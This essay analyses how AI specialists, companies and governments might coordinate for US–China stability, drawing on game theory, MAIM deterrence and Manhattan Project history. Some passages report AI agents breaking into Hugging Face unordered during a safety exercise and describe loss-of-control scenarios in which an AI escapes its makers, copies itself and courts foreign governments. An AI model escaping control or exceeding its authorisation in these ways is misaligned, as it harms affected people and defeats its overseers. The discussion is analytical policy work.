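# Coordination among AI specialists, governments and companies: the historical models and what they imply for geopolitical stability

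## Who has to coordinate, over what, and what would count as stability?

Coordination means adjusting one's conduct to that of others on shared terms. In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), specialists, companies and governments would have to coordinate. Specialists are the scientists and engineers who understand and build the technology. Companies have the computing hardware, the models and the money. Governments, which increasingly treat AI as a source of national power, make laws, command armed forces and conduct diplomacy. Many people now believe that relations between the great powers, especially the United States and China, will stay stable only if these groups coordinate, and they look to the nuclear age and the space race for precedents.

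The groups would coordinate over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists analysis, coding, scientific reasoning, synthetic media and workflows that run by themselves among the work such systems can support. This year's frontier models will soon be ordinary, so a rule that names particular models will become outdated.

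Frontier AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that, like nuclear technology, it has both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, finds the label too weak for AI and prefers "omni-use". The same model can help with medical research, logistics or weapon design, and a user can switch between them by typing a different request. Models are also easy to copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, other people can run it with far less computing power than the training took. So a government cannot easily give up the military uses of AI and keep the civilian ones, the way most states have with nuclear technology.

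Few governments want to give up anything. Wallsten notes that Donald Trump has called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", Xi Jinping has ordered a "whole-of-nation" approach, and Emmanuel Macron has presented French investment as a fight for sovereignty.

### What each party holds

Private companies, rather than states, increasingly control access to the most advanced compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, describe how firms like Google and OpenAI build the models, Nvidia and TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the cloud infrastructure. Regulators mostly lack the computing resources, staff and legal authority to evaluate a proprietary model independently, so they rely on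 what developers choose to report. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues reckon is less than a major AI company spends in a week.

Specialists have early knowledge of risks, which neither a budget nor a statute can replace quickly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026, that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They are describing their own job, so they may be overstating this a little, but a regulator who waits for the company's report will certainly learn of risks later than they do.

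Specialists lack the power to act on what they know. A researcher can warn, refuse or resign, but none of that slows the field by much. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. In their letter, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they explain that every company and country feels strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, slightly overstates the request.

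Companies need governments too, for things that money cannot buy. *Gambling with our lives* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that AI firms fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to pause. A joint slowdown might therefore need government approval even if every chief executive wanted it. Nor can a company sign a treaty with Beijing or lawfully defend a data centre against a foreign military.

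### Where their interests part

Mutual need does not make for common interests, as three disputes from the autumn of 2026 show.

The first parties to consider are specialists and their employers. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote their letter a week after OpenAI fired them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep frontier models monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow a model's reasoning. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that was investigating an OpenAI security incident. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI's research leaders deny this in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant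 breach of trust’* reproduces. They say that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not said what the breach was. Either way, there is a conflict of interest. Specialists who want rival companies to adopt common limits have to discuss how their own firm's models work with people outside it, and a firm competing with those rivals has good commercial reasons to keep that secret.

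Governments often want rules that AI companies resist. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that firms have every incentive to push back against transparency requirements and limits on capability. In September 2026, though, the positions were reversed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay saying that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and The Irish Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Two weeks later Trump told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about China, not answering Amodei, but companies that want Washington to organise a common slowdown are unlikely to get one from a president who holds this view. It is also unclear how much they want one, since both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing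 to list their shares.

The dispute between Washington and Beijing is over chips as much as over rules. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The same day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quoted him. He estimated that the United States leads by at least a year. Neither side has much reason to stop, because a leader has less to gain from common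 limits than a pursuer does, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited by VOA.

### What strategic stability means

The word "stability" comes from nuclear strategy, and diplomats use it loosely. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports that the American arms negotiator Edward Warner distinguished three senses. In the narrowest, nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. In a broader one, nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other. In the broadest, states have peaceful and harmonious relations. Xi seems to mean something near the broadest sense when he speaks of a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability".

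In the narrow sense, strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first (crisis stability) or to race for a decisive advantage (arms-race stability). Only this sense is much use for testing whether stability needs coordination. If stability instead means harmonious relations, it already includes a good deal of coordination, so the claim that it needs coordination could not be false.

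The idea of crisis stability goes back to the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that the fear of a surprise attack can itself be a reason to attack. If each side's missiles could destroy the other's on the ground, a government that doesn't want war may still fire first in a bad enough crisis, because waiting looks more dangerous. Soviet war plans in the 1960s, for example, rested entirely on pre-empting an American attack, according to Acton, not least because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to pre-empt too. Early American plans also relied heavily on pre-emption.

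The same fear also affects what states build, though more slowly, and this is called arms-race instability. Until 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a small force of long-range nuclear weapons. Then he learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This appears to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba. Worries about whether his forces would survive an attack also seem to have prompted the large build-up of long-range weapons that he authorised that year. Acton regards both kinds of instability as one phenomenon, rooted in vulnerability, that plays out over minutes in one case and years in the other.

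Critics have long complained that this misses why wars happen. Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse argued in 1988 that it treats a misunderstanding about who is about to attack as the main motive for attacking. Acton concedes that the chief causes of war are political, but argues that when politics has gone wrong, it still matters a great deal whether anyone feels pressed to shoot first. Stability in this sense is therefore less than peace, since a stable rivalry can still be thoroughly hostile.

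### How AI could upset it

OpenAI has itself written that AI is becoming capable enough to begin disrupting the foundations of international stability. Three developments worry people most.

A sudden decisive lead is the closest to the original nuclear concern. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a state's ability to get its way indefinitely in every field of power. A state would gain this advantage through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with ever less human involvement, turning a lead of months into one that rivals can't close. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave a nuclear power unable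 to retaliate if attacked.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts it, because he thinks countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, had devised them. Other sceptics expect spies to erase any lead before long. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear can be dangerous even if it is unfounded, since a government that believes its deterrent is about to fail will be quick to attack. This seems right, and it fits Acton's definition, which counts perceived incentives as well as real ones. But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why an attack might not come. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture China or the United States risking nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless research. The danger grows if the other side can see the explosive phase under way.

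In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that act on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI safety exercise, although nobody had ordered the attack. If they had shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an act of war. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. The Cold War carried a similar risk of misjudgment. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, one side or the other mistakenly believed several times that it was under missile attack, according to the Carnegie Moscow Center.

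Another risk is loss of control, in which an AI system in one country escapes its makers and harms people in another. Such a system could copy itself across the internet. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who imagines one sending its source code to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. People disagree about how likely any of this is. Rendall and colleagues also cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

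Loss of control fits the nuclear definition of stability badly, because the threat comes from the AI rather than a rival. It is connected to stability indirectly, because racing encourages developers to skimp on safety, which makes loss of control more likely, and a government that expected another country to lose control of its AI would have a motive to attack that country's data centres first.

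### Four forms of coordination

People who call for coordination can mean quite different arrangements, and the historical models sort into four.

| Form | What the parties do | Historical case | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | Specialists, companies and government inside one state build something quickly | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | A national programme to reach human-level AI first |
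| Joint ownership | Several states or companies build and run a technology through one body | CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva | A "CERN for AI" |
| Mutual restraint | Each party forgoes or limits something on condition that the others do too | The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | A slowdown that every frontier developer observes |
| Information exchange | The parties share warnings, safety methods or data, and limit nothing | The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow | The US–China channel for AI incidents |

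All four have serious advocates. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends the CERN model, which it describes as a treaty-backed consortium that pools money and infrastructure under common oversight. The July letter points toward mutual restraint. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel in September 2026.

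These forms of coordination affect stability differently. Mobilisation is very thorough coordination, but it may frighten a rival into reacting as Khrushchev did. The ABM Treaty addressed that kind of fear by limiting missile defences. A state with a good shield can strike first and stop the few surviving missiles fired back, so each side's shield gives the other a reason to build more missiles and to fire them early. The treaty's preamble, quoted in Russia in Global Affairs, links limits on such defences to both curbing the race in offensive arms and lowering the risk of nuclear war, the two halves of the definition of stability. A hotline can clear up a false alarm, but it leaves both sides able to strike.

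The most suitable form of coordination also depends on the technology. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. If AI is dangerous but easily accessible, looser arrangements like those for genetic engineering might work better.

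### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that relations between the great powers cannot stay stable while frontier AI is developed unless specialists, companies and governments coordinate. The weak form is that coordination makes instability less likely, though relations might stay stable without it.

The strong and weak forms need different evidence. A long period of stability between rivals who coordinated on nothing would count heavily against the strong form without undermining the weak one. Testing the weak form requires judging whether an agreement lowered the incentive to strike or to race compared with what would have happened without it, and no single case can settle that.

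Arbatov (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, holds a nuclear version of the strong form, in which deterrence can support international security only together with negotiated agreements and otherwise feeds an endless arms race. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) article is less demanding. It recommends unilateral and parallel restraint, along with open lines of communication, for a future in which the arms control treaties have probably lapsed. Parallel restraint counts as coordination if each government holds back because it sees the other doing so and they have some shared understanding of the terms, but not if each holds back purely for its own reasons, however similar the result looks from outside. Calling both coordination would make the strong form true by definition.

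Most of the experts who spoke to VOA about the US–China channel take a view close to the weak form. They expect no breakthrough, but think a modest exchange of information could still build some confidence. Wilkinson and colleagues think anything binding is close to impossible under present conditions, and suspect that only a crisis will change that, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. If they are right, and if stability requires coordination, as the strong form holds, the great powers will not have stability until a crisis has led them to coordinate.

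## Is stability between rivals possible without coordination?

The strong form of the claim is partly about incentives, so it can be tested with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If rivals with no treaty and no trust would still hold back out of self-interest alone, the strong form is doubtful.

### When holding back pays

Suppose two countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each decides whether to race for more capable AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both have spent the money and run the risks and neither is ahead. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing is better whatever the other country does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back doesn't help by itself, because each country still gains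 by breaking it.

Repetition can help. Let the countries face the same choice every year, and let each value next year's payoff at a fraction δ (delta, the discount factor) of this year's. Both follow a simple rule: hold back until the other races, then race forever. Call the temptation to race alone T (5), the reward for joint restraint R (3) and the punishment of a joint race P (1). A country that always holds back gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A country that cheats gets T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

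R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A country with a discount factor of 0.9 passes easily. Restraint is worth 30 to it and cheating only 14.

Restraint is harder to sustain if the AI race might not last. Suppose that each year there is a 50% chance that someone wins outright and the contest ends. Next year's payoff then arrives only half the time, so the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Restraint is now worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, so an equally patient country races. It does so whenever the yearly chance of an outright win is above about 44%. Even this calculation overstates the case for restraint, because it ignores the likelihood that the country that races is the one that wins.

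A belief in a sudden decisive lead can destroy restraint, even if the belief is false. Reputation has the same weakness, because it restrains states only if they value their future dealings with each other. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that if the great powers had no technical means of halting each other's AI development, they would keep an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

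In the repeated game, both countries restrain themselves on terms they both understand. That is a form of coordination, even without a signed agreement, so the game is weaker evidence than it first appears against the strong claim that stability requires coordination. It does show that restraint can last without a treaty or a world government, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

The payoffs may also be wrong. If a race could end in war or in an AI that nobody controls, winning it alone may be worth less than not having it. Change the numbers so that joint restraint gives each country 4, a lone racer gets 3, both get 2 if both race, and a lone restrainer still gets 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both countries now like joint restraint best, but holding back alone is still the worst outcome. If p is the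 probability that the other side holds back, restraint gives an expected 4p, while racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint pays only if

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3.

A government that puts the chance at 60% should therefore race, even though it would rather that nobody did.

The kind of coordination the United States and China need depends heavily on which game they are in. In the stag hunt, information exchange might be enough, because it only has to raise p above two-thirds. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a government that learns its rival will hold back still does better by racing. Specialists may have more influence than their lack of formal power suggests, because good evidence that a lone winner would also be in danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, provided both governments believed it.

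### Why defensive states frighten each other

In the stag hunt, doubt about the other side's intentions is enough to start a race. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) why such doubt is hard to remove. The steps one state takes to make itself safer can make others less safe, and they respond in kind. This security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones.

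In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how far AI meets these conditions. Sarah Kreps points out that outsiders can count missiles, but progress in AI is harder to observe because it sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. There is a little more hope about the balance between attack and defence. James Fearon guesses that AI would favour conventional defenders, because better surveillance and targeting hurt whoever has to cross open ground.

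Kreps argues that if uncertainty is the danger, the long, uncertain period before human-level AI arrives is the worst part, and a faster and more open race would be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed is the problem, because it leads developers to cut corners. His case seems stronger, because her argument requires a race that is both fast and transparent, and she admits that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may lose out.

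In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had already suggested a way for enemies to ease this problem. They argued that even enemies share some interests. Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, limit the damage if one comes, and spend less on preparing for it. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that served these interests, whether a treaty, an informal understanding, or a change that one side makes in the hope that the other will follow. A state might even make both sides safer without giving up any weapons, for example by protecting its missiles better so that it no longer had to fire them early.

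This requires much less than friendship, and Washington and Moscow later achieved it. It also makes the strong form of the claim more plausible, since stability might require only limited coordination.

### A race in which safety slows you down

Both games treat racing as a single choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how much safety a racer would give up to win.

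In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

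Start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε. It stops trimming when the gain equals the loss:

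se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity both lower safety, as one would expect.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own to s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the fraction of the payoff it loses when a rival wins. These are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the runner-up a reason to race. A large lead therefore leaves room for caution, but a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

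There is a case in between, in which teams know only their own capability. Strong teams are then careful and weak ones gamble. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
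| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they don't know where they stand, because they then have no particular reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak does have a reason, and so does a leader that knows its rivals are close. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the last row, teams are safer knowing about every team than knowing only about themselves.

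In 2013 the three authors considered the assumption of ignorance fairly realistic, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish their models' scores on shared tests, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic now. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Stafford and colleagues (2022), using a related model, also found closely matched rivals especially dangerous. They found that investment in safety can raise the risk too, by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

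This does not necessarily mean that rivals should keep secrets from each other, because restraint in the repeated game depends on seeing what the other side does. Knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise is different from knowing how far ahead it is, and the teams in the model have made no promises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements to escape the race to the bottom, as well as mergers between teams, and they warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

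The percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the model has only one race, one winner and no precautions that improve a product. But real races are also dangerous when they are close, hostile and have many entrants, even if every entrant behaves sensibly.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Ordinary nuclear deterrence is the simplest candidate for stability without coordination. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. He expects this protection to outlast human-level AI. A strike that disarmed a well-prepared nuclear power would need thousands of steps to go right without a rehearsal. The target could also add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. A colleague suggested to Fearon that it could even keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal or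 Lake Superior.

If Fearon is right, crisis stability may not need much coordination. The same doesn't hold for arms-race stability, because most of these countermeasures are new weapons or new hiding places. He notes that American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

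In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also want deterrence to restrain the AI race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

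"Superintelligence Strategy" treats mutual deterrence less as a treaty to negotiate than as the way states will behave anyway. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence fears that the rival may keep control of the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either fear gives the government a reason to interfere, and data centres are large and fragile enough to make interference fairly easy. It could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper argues that no state would bid for dominance knowing that rivals could respond this way.

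Mutual deterrence is attractive because it does not require rivals to trust each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that it also has the advantage of slowing both sides down, instead of speeding them up as a race does.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument for MAIM. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a bid for AI dominance can itself count as an act of war. It adds that spies and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their job. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM would introduce something new, but it doesn't make the target of sabotage less likely to retaliate.

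Another dispute is whether there is anything to deter. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. AI Frontiers answers that the danger comes from fully autonomous AI research, a volatile process in which a short lead could grow very quickly. Neither side can prove its case because nobody has seen such a process run its course, but deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on who is right.

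The scheme is weakest where it relies on what states believe about their rivals' progress. A state can sabotage a bid for dominance only if it notices one, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. A government could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and bomb a harmless data centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes a similar assumption behind a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted countries to agree on a written moratorium and be willing to destroy data centres that broke it. Enforcement by sabotage works only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt.

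Sabotage may also have little lasting effect. *Against racing to AGI* expects deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it permanently. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, likewise did not end Iran's nuclear programme. Worse, developers will protect themselves. If they become very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, their rivals will have only missiles left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

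Nuclear strategists could seek stability by protecting the weapons while leaving the cities vulnerable. With AI, the data centre is both what rivals fear and what they would attack, so protecting it removes the deterrent and leaving it exposed invites attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) discourages racing by making a first strike the normal response to a rival's progress, so it gives up crisis stability to gain arms-race stability.

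"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, acknowledges some of these problems and suggests ways to keep the arrangement stable. States should tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and perhaps allow inspections. These are sensible suggestions, but they require states to adjust their conduct on shared terms, which is a form of coordination. Without these measures, MAIM looks more like an alternative to coordination, but it is also more likely to end in war.

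### Keeping a lead

The opposite approach is to build a lead large enough that the race stops mattering. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, because the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between rivals. Even at maximum enmity, a leader can take every precaution if its lead is as large as everything a rival could gain by dropping all precautions. It can do so without trusting or inspecting anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that the United States could give up part of a healthy lead to get safety right.

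Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China could be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then copy them, if it expects to be better at using it.

Finke puts the US lead over China at around seven months, less than the year or more that Trump claims. Precautions that delayed US developers by longer than that would use up the lead, even with chip export controls to hold China back. Brundage cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies are years away from being able to keep out sophisticated state attackers, so a rival could also close the gap by stealing a model it couldn't build.

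A lead that did hold could alarm rivals even more. According to AI Frontiers' defence of MAIM, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also reject seeking such a lead in "The Manhattan Trap", which Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarises. Using game theory, they conclude that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy. MAIM and the pursuit of a commanding lead cannot both work, because MAIM's threats are meant to prevent such a lead.

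The most serious difficulty is that the United States has the lead, but its companies are racing each other. A seven-month lead over China doesn't help a company whose nearest competitor is also American. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He adds that outside testing before a release lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. For the country to use its lead for safety, these companies would have to slow down together. So even this strategy needs coordination, though among fewer parties and without Beijing.

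Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come closer to doing without coordination. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries build, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. A country can do this alone, and rivals are less tempted to attack if they think they are unlikely to succeed. Mueller acknowledges in his earlier chapter that the defender must invest in advance and has a great deal to protect, while the attacker can pick whatever remains exposed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which require the rival to take part.

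### Can deterrence cover accidents?

Deterrence works by changing someone's decision, so it cannot prevent accidents. Nobody ordered July's break-in at Hugging Face, for example, so the threat of retaliation could not have prevented it.

Deterrence can still discourage the gambles that make accidents likely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain a state that would otherwise let AI systems improve themselves unsupervised, since its rivals would fear it losing control of them as much as they would fear it winning. For AI agents that someone has deliberately released, they rely on nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous systems out of the wrong hands. This division makes sense, but it doesn't cover a careful developer who isn't seeking dominance and whose system fails anyway.

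Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects such failures. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which some technologies are so complex and tightly connected that they will occasionally fail however well people run them. His remedy is again resilience, and he argues that a country that recovers quickly from AI accidents could overtake one that reached advanced AI first. This gives a country good reason to prepare on its own, but preparation offers less protection when the accident starts abroad, because a government cannot inspect or repair a rival's systems.

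Sabotage threats can make accidents more dangerous too. Fearon notes that when a heavily networked military system breaks down, its owners may not know whether an adversary interfered or the fault is their own. He thinks this uncertainty could be mildly good for peace, because commanders who doubt their equipment will be slower to start a war. It looks much less reassuring under MAIM, where a government that expects sabotage could mistake a failed training run for an attack and retaliate, unless its rival could convince it otherwise.

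## How did the Manhattan Project bind scientists, government and industry together?

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of mobilisation. Before it existed, some of the physicists who later worked on it had tried to coordinate on their own to stop knowledge from spreading.

### The physicists' moratorium

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released two or more neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep work on fission quiet.

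On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium did emit neutrons. In the actual letter he was vaguer, and mainly told Joliot that a cable might follow. No cable came, and Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did without mentioning secrecy, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

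Szilard tried again in March, after Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and nearly succeeded. His friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, so that they could prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

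Joliot refused to withhold publication. The US government's account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to one letter that an American group had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone joined the scheme. Weart found that Joliot also believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years off, and doubted that private copies would stay out of German hands. He expected somebody else to break ranks and publish first, which could cost his team the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have influenced him more.

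Joliot's fear that others would publish resembles the doubt that starts a race in the stag hunt. After he refused to withhold his results, Columbia published too. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

The moratorium finally took hold in 1940. In February Szilard (1940) asked the *Physical Review* to hold back one of his papers, explaining that the government had shown some interest in the subject. This was true, but it overstated the government's interest. When the government's uranium committee met in April, it only suggested to him that the scientists censor themselves.

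In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a National Research Council committee to persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group released the harmless papers and circulated the rest privately, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. Within weeks, the group controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, without any government order. Breit had to deal with only one country's journals, and the German army was overrunning France at the time. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

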